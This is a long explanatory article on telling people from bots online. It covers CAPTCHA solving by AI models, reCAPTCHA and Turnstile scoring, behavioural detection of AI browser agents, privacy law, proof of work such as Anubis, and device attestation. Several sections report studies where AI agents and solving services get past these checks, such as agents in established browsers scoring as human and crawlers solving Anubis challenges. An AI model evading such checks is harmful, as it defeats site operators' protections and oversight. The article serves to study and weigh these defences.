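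Their advice to keep rewording the instructions looks weaker. It is meant to stop attackers from settling on one set of directions for the model. But in their own experiments, clearer instructions hardly helped the models, which suggests that the models could already follow the ordinary wording well.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, a design from February 2026, also relies on counting and on structure that is hard to see at a glance. Wang and colleagues took from it the hole-counting puzzles that defeated every model in the COGNITION study, and a puzzle about counting symbols in a partly covered pattern. Seven model configurations together solved the symbol-counting puzzle in 6 of 210 attempts. The best solved it 10% of the time, or about 27% with three tries.

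### Waving at a webcam

In June 2026 Google began testing a reCAPTCHA challenge that asks visitors to make hand gestures on camera instead of solving a puzzle. Google's *Hand gesture verification* explains that the site asks for camera access and records one or more short videos of gestures such as a wave. Software finds 21 points on the knuckles of the hand, and Google uses their positions to decide whether a live person is there. Biometric Update's *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification* compares this with other checks that use the body or its movements to tell people from bots.

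Google has published no pass rates for people or bots. Tom's Hardware reported that testers got past the check soon after it appeared. Even if the hand recognition were perfect, Google would still have to infer where the video came from, just as the server has to infer where typed letters came from.

People who can't make the gestures can still use the visual and audio challenges. They need that option, and W3C had already warned that a check based on a single physical feature excludes people who lack it. But according to Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (2026), visitors who fail the gesture test also get the old puzzles. The gesture test therefore only briefly delays a bot that can solve those puzzles.

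Google promises never to link the videos to a visitor's identity, to delete them after the check and to record no sound, but it doesn't state how long it keeps the knuckle positions. It also says that its general privacy policy covers the information it collects, which left Android Authority unsure whether Google stores anything. Even if Google keeps every promise, a visitor has to trust it with camera access for tasks such as resetting a password.

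### How long the gaps lasted

Someone can always find a puzzle that people solve and current models don't, but whether it helps a website depends on how long that gap lasts.

| Challenge | Introduced | First strong published result against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA's distorted text | 2007 | 2013, 99.8% of words | about 6 years |
| Asirra's cats and dogs | 2007 | 2008, 10% of challenges | about 1 year |
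| reCAPTCHA's first picture grids | 2014 | 2016, 71% of challenges | about 2 years |
| Open CaptchaWorld's 20 puzzle types | May 2025 | November 2026, "largely solved" | 18 months |
| Google's hand gestures | June 2026 | by 2 July 2026 | about a month at most |

These gaps are rough upper limits, because attackers don't publish and a puzzle may survive only because no researcher has tried to break it. Open CaptchaWorld is a test collection and protects no real site. The rows don't prove a steady decline, since the gap for Asirra was already short in 2008, but nothing introduced since 2014 has lasted as long as reCAPTCHA's distorted text.

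The weakness that the eye puzzle exploits may have disappeared too. The 0% scores on that puzzle come from 2025 models. By November 2026, misplaced clicks explained none of the failures that Ding, Zhai and colleagues examined, though their agents could correct a click that missed. People still did better than GPT-6 Astra on the team's three-dimensional puzzles, scoring 94.1% to its 74.1%.

In principle, a site can widen any gap between the pass rates of people and bots by setting more puzzles, as von Ahn and colleagues showed in 2003. To admit at least 90% of people and no more than 1% of attempts by GPT-6 Astra, a site would have to set 41 puzzles and allow up to four mistakes, given their pass rates on a single puzzle and assuming independent answers. People took about half a minute per puzzle, so signing up would take around 20 minutes. A site could let more bots through, since running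 a large model costs money, but few visitors would put up with even five minutes of puzzles.

That calculation also assumes that the figure for people is accurate, although it comes from three of the study's own authors. Researchers have generally measured the models far more carefully than the people. Wang and colleagues recorded each model's time and cost per puzzle, but took their figures for people from earlier studies of other puzzles. People can be measured more carefully. *Easy Does It*, by Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues, describes how Google's researchers designed two CAPTCHA schemes to be easier for people, starting with a test on more than 27,000 respondents.

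Who tests a puzzle matters as much as how many people test it. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, Mechanical Turk workers scored 81% and Irvine's students 93%. That 12-point difference is more than half the gap between people and GPT-6 Astra. A new puzzle that only its designers or a few students have tried will probably look easier than it is. Blind visitors have the most trouble with these tests, but they don't appear as a separate group in either of the 2023 studies.

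## Scoring the browser and the visitor's behaviour

A website doesn't need a puzzle if it can tell from the visit whether the visitor is a person. The browser reports its version and screen size, the request comes from a network address that may have sent spam before, and a person's hand moves the pointer in an uneven curve. Software can turn this evidence into a risk score while the visitor uses the page. Blind visitors stand to gain the most, as long as the score correctly identifies them as human.

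A site gives up some certainty when it scores visitors, because a score is only an estimate, whereas the server can check whether a typed answer is right. A site that turns away a low-scoring visitor may never find out whether that visitor was a person.

### The checkbox, v3 and Turnstile

Scoring systems use four kinds of signal. Cookies show whether the provider has encountered the browser before. Browser properties, such as fonts, screen resolution, time zone and number of processor cores, together form a "fingerprint" that can single out a browser or expose a fake one. Network reputation covers the type of address the visit comes from and whether abuse has come from it before. Behavioural signals include pointer paths, scrolling and typing rhythm.

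Google introduced its checkbox in December 2014. The visitor ticks "I'm not a robot", and Google decides from the signals whether to accept the tick or show a picture puzzle. Cookies strongly affect that decision. The program that Plesner and colleagues tested was shown about a third as many puzzles when its browser had a real person's cookies and history. In 2017 Google added a version with no box, which shows a puzzle only when the visit looks suspicious. With both versions, the site learns little more than whether the visitor passed.

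reCAPTCHA v3, released in October 2018, has no puzzle to fall back on. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, goes through the exchange. The page loads Google's script and names the action the visitor is taking, such as logging in. Google issues a short-lived token, which the page passes to the site's own server. The server sends the token back to Google with a secret key, and receives the name of the action, the time, the address of the site and a score from 0.0 to 1.0. The scale runs the opposite way from what "risk score" suggests, since values near 1 mean that the visitor is probably a person.

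Google lets each site decide how to act on the score. A site can refuse a login that scores 0.2, ask for a second proof of identity, or hold a comment until a moderator has read it. Most sites use Google's default cut-off of 0.5. The standard reply gives no reasons for the score, so the site's owner can't explain a low score to a customer who complains. A site on the free plan can also lose its protection without noticing, because according to Rijo, v3 gives every visitor a score of 0.9 once the site exceeds a million checks a month.

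Cloudflare launched Turnstile in September 2022 and offered it free to any website. It shows either a box, which may tick itself, or nothing, while scripts check the browser in the background. According to United Nations University, some of these checks are small calculations that the browser has to complete. Cloudflare reported that the switch cut challenges on its own network by 91% and shortened the average challenge from 32 seconds to about one second. Both figures measure convenience for visitors, not how many bots Turnstile stopped.

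| | reCAPTCHA checkbox | reCAPTCHA v3 | Turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor sees | A box, sometimes a picture puzzle | A small badge | A box or nothing |
| Main signals | Cookies, browser, network, behaviour | The same | Browser and network, some behaviour |
| Site receives | Pass or fail | A score from 0 to 1 | Pass or fail |
| Who sets the cut-off | Google | The site | Cloudflare |

reCAPTCHA v3, the version that gives a score, seems to be the most common of these. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four bot defences on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786. Of those sites, 67% used v3, 25% an earlier reCAPTCHA, 5% Turnstile and 3% hCaptcha. The true lead of v3 may be smaller, because Google advises sites to put v3 on every page so that it can observe more behaviour, whereas a checkbox is usually on a sign-up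 page, which this search didn't cover.

### One flagged visitor in six

Suppose 5% of visits to a site come from bots, and a detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people. Out of 10,000 visits, 500 come from bots, and the detector flags 475 of them. The other 9,500 come from people, and it flags 95 of those. One in six of the 570 flagged visits therefore comes from a person.

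In general, if b is the share of visits that are bots, d the share of bots the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the share of flagged visits that are people is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

The rarer bots are, the larger the share of flagged visitors who are people. With the same detector and only 1% bots, more than half of the flagged visitors are people. Better detectors reduce that share. *Invisible, continuous verification*, a marketing page from the bot-detection company Roundtable, advertises 98.8% detection of AI agents and a false alarm rate of 0.2%. If both figures held on a real site where 1% of visits were bots, one in six flagged visitors would still be a person.

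But sites rarely know b. Automated requests made up 57.4% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026. Many of those came from search engines and other crawlers that never try to log in, so a login page may have a much lower share. Such counts also miss automated traffic that neither identifies itself as automated nor matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026).

A false alarm rate of 1% is also an average over visits, and the errors probably don't fall at random. If they did, somebody who logged in 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, which would be a nuisance. But people who block cookies, share an IP address with many strangers or use unusual software will tend to look suspicious on every visit, and on every site that buys the same service. Sites need another way to let these people in, and they usually use a puzzle, which software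 can now solve.

### What moves the v3 score

In 2019, within months of v3's launch, Ismail Akrout, Amal Feriani and Mohamed Akrout attacked it with a program that produced human-looking pointer movements. They trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a reward. According to Ousat and colleagues, it earned a passing score 97.4% of the time, and a later program, trained over months of real interaction, reached up to 99.6%.

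The 97.4% figure comes from a simplified setting in which the pointer moves across a grid. It also applies to v3 as it was in 2019, and Google can change the scoring at any time without notice. Still, the result showed that a site could not treat a good score as proof that a visitor was human.

Ousat and colleagues suspect that a visitor's behaviour on the page matters less than the browser's history. On their own test sites, they tried seven commercial solving services 100 times each. All seven passed the reCAPTCHA checkbox every time, and the six that offered Turnstile passed that every time too. Against reCAPTCHA v3, the services succeeded only 23% of the time on average, and three never scored above 0.5. The researchers think this is because Google scores the browser that requests the token, and a browser in a solving service's data centre has no history that Google would trust.

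So v3 made this kind of abuse more expensive. By the earlier formula, c/p, a 23% pass rate multiplies the cost of a pass by a little over four. But the best service succeeded 63% of the time and charged at most $3 per 1,000 attempts, which comes to less than half a cent per pass, so an account worth one cent would still be worth creating.

The researchers then had four AI agents log in from different browsers, with 20 attempts for each combination. In a fresh browser, v3 gave the agents a score of 0.1, with or without a newly created Google account. When the browser belonged to an established account and had traces of ordinary use, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and v3 blocked none of them. The account made no difference to Turnstile. Whether an agent got past Turnstile depended mainly on how it operated the browser, and one agent got through in every browser while another got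 through in none.

Google's verdict was reasonable in a sense, because the browser did have a real person's history, but the score did not depend on who was using the browser that day. Ousat and colleagues conclude that an attacker pays for a trusted account once and can then reuse it, so the defence adds to the fixed cost F and hardly at all to the cost of each attempt. They also ran 800 attempts with different language models controlling the agent. The agent finished the login in 710 of them, and every one of those scored at least 0.9.

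The researchers made only eight hundred attempts, all on their own quiet sites, and mass abuse would involve far more. Google could notice and suspend an account that signed up for thousands of services in a week, and the attacker would then have to buy another. The tests also covered only Chrome on desktop computers. But they do show that raising the cut-off would not have helped, because the agents already scored as high as a person could.

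### Tests by companies that sell detectors

Most published comparisons of bot detection systems come from companies that sell one. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, written by the company's two founders, compares its own product with reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile and a fingerprinting service. Bots filled in a sign-up form, a survey, a product review, an email form and a psychological experiment. The bots were simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents. Each of these three kinds did each task ten times, so each system was tested on 150 sessions.

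Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's product came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with the fingerprinting service and Turnstile last. Roundtable attributes the order to behavioural analysis, which it says the top three do and the bottom two mostly don't. That is plausible, since a system that caught every simple script and missed everything else would score 33%, the same as the lowest rate.

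The founders acknowledge that the main gap in their test is that it included no people. A system that flagged every visitor would have come first with 100%. They also counted hCaptcha as successful whenever it showed an agent a puzzle, unless the agent solved it, although many agents declined to try and most that did try could solve it easily. ChatGPT agent got past v3 on the sign-up form in their test, whereas Ousat and colleagues recorded low scores for agents in fresh browsers. The site, the date or something about OpenAI's browsers may explain the difference, but nobody outside Google can tell which.

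A test by another company, Resemble AI, found far lower detection rates for its competitors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that six bot-detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while Resemble's own new detector caught at least 98.8%. He notes that the company gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for people. A company that chooses which agents to test and how to disguise them can produce almost any ranking, even unintentionally. Still, both tests found that some widely sold detectors miss most of the agents that drive a real browser.

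### An agent in somebody's own browser

Sites could often detect older bots because they ran in a stripped-down browser on a rented server. Many agents run in the ordinary browser on their user's laptop and share its fingerprint, cookies and home network address. Of the four classes of signal, only behaviour then describes the agent rather than the user.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measured how much each class reveals. The three researchers, from the University of California, Davis, don't sell a detector. They built a website where seven AI agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum, with 1,000 runs per agent. They then trained a program to tell from the records who had visited.

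| Evidence used | Average share of each group's sessions recognised |
|---|---|
| Browser properties | 84% |
| Behaviour | 99.9% |
| Both | 100% |

The browser properties did worse because they mostly described the machine. On the researchers' Mac, three different agents produced an identical fingerprint. The 84% probably overstates how well these properties separate people from agents, because the students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers', so no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. If a student had installed one of these agents, the student and the agent could have had the same fingerprint.

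The agents were easy to distinguish from people by their behaviour. Three of them pasted text into forms instead of typing it, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed much more slowly and far less regularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last. All the agents scrolled in jumps. One reported that it was running on a Mac but used the Windows keyboard shortcut for pasting.

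The Davis program detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The comparison favoured the Davis program, which had trained on the same seven agents doing the same three tasks. Cloudflare has to handle visitors to all the websites it protects, and blocking customers by mistake does it serious harm. Still, the result shows that the agents left enough evidence to be detected.

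How long it will stay there is less clear. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people, and the 2019 result on pointer movement suggests that a program can learn to do so when given an incentive. Some people also behave rather like today's agents, because they use password managers or dictation software that fill in forms without a keystroke. A sample of 56 undergraduates is not enough to establish how often such a detector would flag somebody who controls a computer by voice.

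Even if a site could detect every agent, it would still have to decide which ones to allow. An agent buying one ticket for its user will scroll in the same jumps as one of 5,000 buying tickets for a tout. hCaptcha wrote in early 2026 that few real people used such agents yet and that legitimate ones should identify themselves. It complained that some agent makers were evading detection in the same ways criminals do. By then, Amazon had sent Perplexity cease-and-desist letters over its Comet browser. But agent makers have little reason to identify their agents if websites respond by blocking them.

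### Privacy and the law

Accurate scores depend on personal information. In a 2024 case, Austria's Federal Administrative Court listed the data reCAPTCHA collected, as the law firm Scheja & Partners reports in *reCAPTCHA*. The list, which the court did not consider complete, includes the visitor's IP address, the page they came from, their browser and operating system, mouse movements and keystrokes, time spent on the page, device settings and a unique identification number.

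Critics object that visitors don't see this happening and can't refuse it if they want to log in, and that for most of reCAPTCHA's life the data went to Google, which earns its money from advertising. Searles and colleagues, who ran the Irvine study, argued that reCAPTCHA does little to stop bots and that its main use is tracking people. Google said in 2020 that it never used reCAPTCHA data for personalised advertising. Outsiders can't check this claim, but they haven't shown it to be false. Cookies do affect the score, but that doesn't prove that the score's data are used for advertising.

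Under European law, a site generally needs consent before it reads or stores information on a visitor's device, unless that is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. It also needs a legal basis for handling personal data. Both rules apply without proof of misuse. Most of the dispute is over whether checking for bots counts as necessary.

In March 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the scooter rental company CITYSCOOT €125,000 for three breaches, which are listed in *Geolocation of rental scooters*. One was that the company used reCAPTCHA for creating accounts, logging in and resetting passwords without informing users or asking for their consent. The company said it would stop. The CNIL's main complaint was that CITYSCOOT recorded the position of rented scooters every 30 seconds, so the amount doesn't show what the fine would have been for the reCAPTCHA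 breach alone.

The Austrian case was about reCAPTCHA itself. A visitor to a political party's website had refused consent, but the site sent data to Google through reCAPTCHA anyway, PPC Land reports. The court ruled on 13 September 2024, according to the lawyer Bahr in *BVerwG Österreich*. It held that reCAPTCHA was not technically necessary and that the site had no legitimate interest in using it, according to CCM19, which sells consent banners and so benefits from a strict reading.

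CCM19 also describes a practical difficulty for sites that follow the ruling. They have to keep reCAPTCHA off for visitors who refuse cookies, and then either block those visitors from the form or let them use it without protection. If the form is left unprotected, a bot can avoid reCAPTCHA by refusing cookies.

Germany's data protection authorities are somewhat more lenient. They accept that a security cookie can be necessary for a service the user has requested, if it handles only the data required. The law firm Scheja & Partners argues that reCAPTCHA can't rely on this, because Google doesn't publish exactly what data it collects or how long it keeps the data. By the same reasoning, visitors can't give valid consent either. The firm's opinion doesn't bind courts, but if it is right, German sites have no lawful way to use reCAPTCHA until Google publishes more.

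Google responded to some of this in 2026. In January, *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026), a post by a member of Google's staff, announced that the company would become a "data processor" for reCAPTCHA instead of a "data controller" on 2 April. Under European law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use, while a processor only carries out the controller's instructions. Each website is now the controller. Google promises to use the data only to provide and maintain reCAPTCHA and keep it effective against new threats, and visitors no longer have to accept Google's general privacy policy.

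Using the data for advertising would now break the contract. heise online's *No more data collection frenzy* described the change as shifting power to website operators, but many operators who replied to the announcement thought it mainly shifted responsibility to them. Several asked how they could instruct Google when Google writes the contract and they can only accept it. One, a data protection officer, preferred the new arrangement but worried that a small organisation would have to agree to Google's long cloud terms and track every change to them.

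Scheja & Partners think even less has changed. In their reading, Google's cloud contract had treated the company as a processor since 2022, and the new terms only removed a contradiction. The script still reads data from the visitor's device, and Google still doesn't list what that data is. Two months after the switch, Google introduced a hand-gesture test that referred visitors to its general privacy policy, which was supposed to have stopped applying to reCAPTCHA in April.

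Turnstile has a reputation for protecting privacy better, and it doesn't depend on a Google account. But the consent rule applies whichever company reads a visitor's device, so a site that changes provider still has to show that the check is necessary.

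## Making every request cost computing time

A site can also demand proof of work, a calculation that takes every visitor's computer a little time. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) points out that visitors don't have to do anything and the site needs no personal data, which avoids much of the legal trouble with risk scores. Blind visitors don't need an alternative version either.

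Proof of work lets in any device that finishes the calculation, without trying to tell people from programs. The pass rate, p, is therefore 100%, so the cost of a pass, c/p, is c.

### How the calculation works

The usual version uses a hash, the kind of scrambled value that AltaVista sent with its challenges:

1. The site sends the browser a random string and a difficulty d.
2. The browser adds a number to the string, computes the hash and checks whether it starts with d zero bits. If it doesn't, the browser tries another number.
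3. When the browser finds a number that works, it sends it to the site, which checks it by computing one hash.

Nobody knows a shortcut for a good hash function, so the browser has to keep guessing. Each bit of the hash is zero half the time, so if the site requires d zero bits, a guess succeeds with probability 1/2^d and the browser needs 2^d guesses on average. Requiring one more zero bit doubles the browser's average work, while the site still computes only one hash to check the answer.

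With d = 20, a solution takes an average of 1,048,576 guesses. In a 2026 forum comment, semiquaver reported about 100,000 guesses a second in the browser of a recent iPhone. At that rate, the phone needs about 10 seconds. A laptop making a million guesses a second needs about one second. In *Anubis* (2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy measured about 2 million guesses a second on a small machine that Google's cloud service offers free, which reduces the time to about half a second.

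These times are averages. The chance that a browser is still searching after k times the average is about e^−k, so about one visitor in 20 waits at least three times the average, which is half a minute on the iPhone.

Software matters even more than hardware. A program written for fast hashing made over 200 million guesses a second on the same iPhone, about 2,000 times as many as the phone's browser. An attacker can use such a program, but ordinary visitors have only their browsers.

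Suppose a server costs a thousandth of a cent per second to rent, or 3.6 cents an hour. If each request requires half a second of calculation, 1,000 requests cost the attacker half a cent. The table shows how long the calculation would have to take to cost as much as the attacker stood to gain or save. The values for the account and the ticket are only examples.

| What the attacker gets | Value | Server time that costs as much | Same calculation in the iPhone's browser |
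|---|---|---|---|
| One spam message from a webmail account (2010 estimate) | $0.00001 | 1 second | 21 seconds |
| One CAPTCHA answer at the lowest wages of 2010 | $0.0005 | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| One new account | $0.01 | 17 minutes | 6 hours |
| One ticket resold at a $20 profit | $20 | 23 days | 16 months |

Proof of work can't make bulk sign-ups or ticket touting unprofitable, because visitors' phones would have to work for six hours, which no site can require. It might work only against abuse that earns a tiny amount each time.

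### Postage for email

Proof of work began as a defence against spam. In 1992 the cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should do a calculation before sending each email. The delay would hardly bother someone who wrote a few emails a day, but a spammer would not have enough computing time to send emails in bulk.

Unlike their scheme, Adam Back's Hashcash, which he devised independently and published in 1997, did not need a central authority with a secret key. The sender looks for a string that includes the recipient's address and the time, and whose hash starts with enough zeros. A spammer therefore can't use one solution for many recipients or save it for later.

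Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how long the calculation would have to take if every email required one. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. The scheme would work only if it let each computer send far more than that and still stopped spammers.

They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. A computer, its electricity and its connection cost about $1 a day. Spammers charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, so a computer had to send 20,000 a day to break even. Requiring a 4.3-second calculation for each email would limit a computer to about that number. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and advertisers of mortgages or fake medicines could afford that again. If the spammer's own pay was counted as a cost, making spam unprofitable at this price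 meant limiting each computer to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds.

That is 33 times what the average computer sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles of the time took four times as long on a slow computer as on a fast one, so the margin was only about eightfold.

Spammers could also avoid paying for computing by using other people's computers, as many already did. A virus called MyDoom had infected roughly a million machines in January 2004. Laurie and Clayton wanted spam to fall to 1% of legitimate email, which meant 250 million spam messages a day. If spammers controlled a million machines, each could send no more than 250 messages a day, so every email would have to take nearly six minutes of computing. That limit was about four times the number of emails the average computer sent.

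Many legitimate senders send far more email than average. In a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, but some sent hundreds, and 0.6% to 1.6% of customers exceeded the daily limits. People also tend to send email in bursts, while a spammer's machine can calculate all night. The limits would have delayed 5% to 13% of customers if applied hourly.

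The argument is strong against a scheme that requires the same computation from every sender for every email. Back replied that his own use of Hashcash did not require this and only made spam filters less likely to discard genuine email by mistake. He also mentioned a system that required computation only for a first contact. Laurie (2004), in a reply on the same mailing list, accepted that such additions might change the calculations but said proof of work could not be a complete solution on its own.

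Others tried to make spammers do more computing work than everyone else. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed imposing the work on email that a filter had already flagged as likely spam. According to CircleID, a site about internet policy, Camp and Liu combined proof of work with a record of each sender's reputation, and Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the original idea unusable. Both proposals need a way to recognise suspicious senders, so they depend on something very like a risk score.

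### From sign-up forms to whole websites

Website owners had reason to hope for better results, since a visitor may need to solve only one calculation to submit a form. Friendly Captcha, from a German company, and ALTCHA, an open-source program that sites can run themselves, replace the puzzle on a form with a calculation that the visitor's device does in the background. Cloudflare also gives traffic it considers suspicious calculations that take a lot of computing time.

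*NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a design in which the browser must complete a calculation, typically taking one or two seconds, before an image challenge. The paper argues that this "fundamentally disrupts the economics of large-scale attacks", because 100,000 challenges would take several days of computing. At one to two seconds each, the calculations would take 28 to 56 hours on one machine, which costs $1 to $2 at the rental price above. Human solvers would have charged at least $50 for the same number of answers in 2010.

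The best-known revival is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after AI crawlers overloaded Iaso's own server. A crawler is a bot that follows links and copies the pages it finds, in this case probably to train AI models. Anubis makes a new visitor's browser do a calculation before it can load any page on the site. By default, a solution is valid for a week.

By July 2025 people had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. Its users included UNESCO and the Linux desktop project GNOME. Many users were small open-source projects whose servers generate each page on request, so a crawler can accidentally overload them.

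The early results looked excellent. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that only about 3.2% of requests to GNOME got past Anubis. The rest didn't all come from bots, since they included requests from people who had turned off scripts or closed the page. But operators wanted less load on their servers, and Iaso (2025) said in *My responses to The Register* that load fell so far on some servers that the operators thought they had taken their sites offline by accident.

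### The arithmetic and the crawlers

Anubis sets its difficulty in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so one step up means 16 times the work.

| Anubis difficulty | Zero bits | Average guesses | iPhone browser | Small cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (default in 2025) | 16 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 8 seconds |

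Anubis had stopped Ormandy from reading the Linux kernel's archives in his usual way. In August 2025 he calculated how much computing time a crawler would need to get past it. He assumed that 11,508 sites used Anubis, one for each person who had marked the project as a favourite on GitHub. At difficulty 4, a free cloud machine could do the computation for a week's access to all of them in about six minutes. He concluded that the cost to an AI company was practically zero, and that Anubis mainly kept out people with weak devices.

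His figure assumes that a crawler needs only one solution per site. Many crawlers spread their requests over huge numbers of network addresses, and a site can demand a new solution from each. On 6 August 2026 Magnus Viernickel, who helps run a server for the Haskell programming language, reported that one kind of bot had used 1.4 million addresses in about a day. But 1.4 million solutions would cost only about 44 cents at difficulty 4, and $7 at difficulty 5.

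In a comment on a discussion that flexagoon started, tptacek explains why slow calculations work better against password guessing than against crawlers. Somebody guessing passwords makes millions of wrong guesses for each right one, so slowing down every guess takes up far more of the attacker's computing time than of the password owner's. A crawler wastes no calculations, because every solution gets its operator a page they want.

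Anubis had early success even though its calculation took little computing time. Part of the reason, according to Iaso, is that simple crawlers download pages without running scripts, and Anubis forced their operators to switch to full browsers, which need much more memory and computing. Iaso said this happened even on sites that turned the proof of work off. The early success therefore shows that many crawlers couldn't run scripts or that their operators didn't bother, and it is only weak evidence that the calculation itself took too much computing.

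Some operators did bother to get their crawlers past Anubis at Codeberg, a non-commercial site in Berlin that hosts software projects. The Register reported that August that the crawlers were slowing the site badly. According to a summary, *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, Codeberg traced some of them to networks run by Huawei.

*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) gives the fullest account. Konstantin Ryabitsev runs the servers that hold the Linux source code, and had put Anubis in front of them about a year earlier. At difficulty 4 the bots gave up immediately, but after a few months they came back and solved the challenges. Difficulty 5 kept them out for a few more months, but by August 2026 bots were solving that too.

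The code archive was then receiving about 6 million requests a day for individual changes to the code. Anubis stopped 66% of them, and 33% came with a solution. Ryabitsev estimated that only about 2% of the site's traffic was legitimate. These shares are rough because the bots look like ordinary browsers. In another post from around that time, Ryabitsev wrote that Anubis and some extra filtering stopped about 45%. Still, if the requests that Anubis stopped would have taken as much computing work as the rest, it was reducing the servers' load by roughly half to two thirds.

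The crawlers could easily afford the remaining third of requests. If each of those 2 million requests needed its own solution at difficulty 5, the work would take a million seconds on the small cloud machine and cost about $10 a day. That is equivalent to running 12 processor cores all day, while the site uses 14 to 16 of its 90 cores to answer crawlers. The cost could be lower, since each address typically made four or five requests and one solution might cover them all, but it could be several times higher if the crawlers did the work in full browsers.

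The crawlers' operators may not be doing the calculations on their own computers. Many of the requests came through home internet connections, including those of smart televisions whose apps pass on other people's traffic. Some people in the discussion with Ryabitsev thought the operators did the calculations on central servers, but nobody there could tell. If the televisions do the calculations, the 2004 objection about hijacked machines applies again.

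### What the maintainers tried next

Raising the difficulty again would have hurt readers first. At difficulty 5, phones already needed a few seconds and became uncomfortably warm, and Ryabitsev wrote that at 6 the site would be usable only by "extremely patient people". The developers of Haiku, a small operating system, had lowered the difficulty to 4 in 2025 after people with weaker computers complained, according to their forum thread *Fighting bad bots*.

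Anubis can also give visitors different amounts of work. The project's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* shows settings in which mildly suspicious visitors get a check with no proof of work, and more suspicious ones get proof of work at difficulty 2, which takes 256 guesses on average. Gardner-Stephen proposed this approach for email. The notice that Anubis shows to visitors, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, calls proof of work a placeholder until the developers get better at recognising automated browsers. Ryabitsev was also considering identifying crawlers by how their software sets up encrypted connections, but called it "a losing game".

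Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (September 2026) announced an optional calculation that needs a lot of memory as well as processor time. Memory speed varies less between computers than processor speed does, so a fast server gains less of an advantage. Dwork and others had used the same idea in 2003 to get the fourfold difference that Laurie and Clayton assumed.

If the new calculation did as well, a version that took a phone 10 seconds would take a server 2.5 seconds, and 1,000 solutions would cost the attacker 2.5 cents instead of half a cent. That could matter to somebody copying billions of nearly worthless pages. But to make an attacker lose money on an account worth one cent, the calculation would still have to take a user's phone over an hour.

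Ryabitsev also turned off features that take a lot of computing to run or create endless links for crawlers to follow, which made the site somewhat less useful to readers. The archive holds about 922 copies of the Linux code, most with the same 1.48 million changes, so a crawler can request the same change hundreds of times. Anyone can download the entire history with a single command, which would use far fewer resources for both the crawler and the archive.

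*Do-the-work instead of proof-of-work, for Git hosting* (2026) suggests putting the visitor's computing time to better use. Under Anubis, the visitor's device does throwaway calculations, and the server then does as much work as before. The post presents a code archive that instead sends the browser stored files and has it assemble the page. A crawler can still copy everything, but its own machines have to do the work that used to overload the server.

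## Vouching for the device

Proof of work requires computing time, which an attacker can rent for a fraction of a cent. A phone, laptop or security key costs far more. If a site could limit how many times a day each device got in, mass abuse would take a lot of hardware, and ordinary visitors wouldn't have to wait. But a site can't rely on browsers' reports to count devices, because software can report anything. Device attestation gives the site better evidence by providing a cryptographic statement about the device and its software, rooted in the device's hardware.

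### A key that never leaves the chip

Attestation relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature but can't forge one. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a signing key into a chip designed never to release it. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching verification key belongs to one of its products.
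2. When a visitor arrives, the site sends the device a new random message, so that an answer recorded on an earlier visit won't work.
3. The chip signs the message, in some systems only after the visitor touches a sensor. It may also sign a description of the device and the software running on it.
4. The site checks the signature, then checks that the certificate comes from a manufacturer it trusts.

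In some systems, another company does the check and passes only the result to the site. Either way, the site learns that an approved device has just answered. How much more it learns depends on what the chip signs, which varies widely among the systems tried since 2021.

### Cloudflare's security keys

In 2021 Cloudflare began testing attestation in place of a CAPTCHA, with the small USB security keys that some people use to log in. Meunier says in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* that the visitor clicks "I am human", plugs in the key or holds it against a phone, and touches it. Meunier puts the process at five seconds and at most three clicks.

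If every key had its own attestation certificate, Cloudflare could have recognised the key's owner on every site it protects. Manufacturers therefore use the same certificate for a whole batch of keys, so Cloudflare learned a key's make and batch. One industry standard sets the minimum batch at 100,000 devices, although Meunier notes that some manufacturers' batches are smaller.

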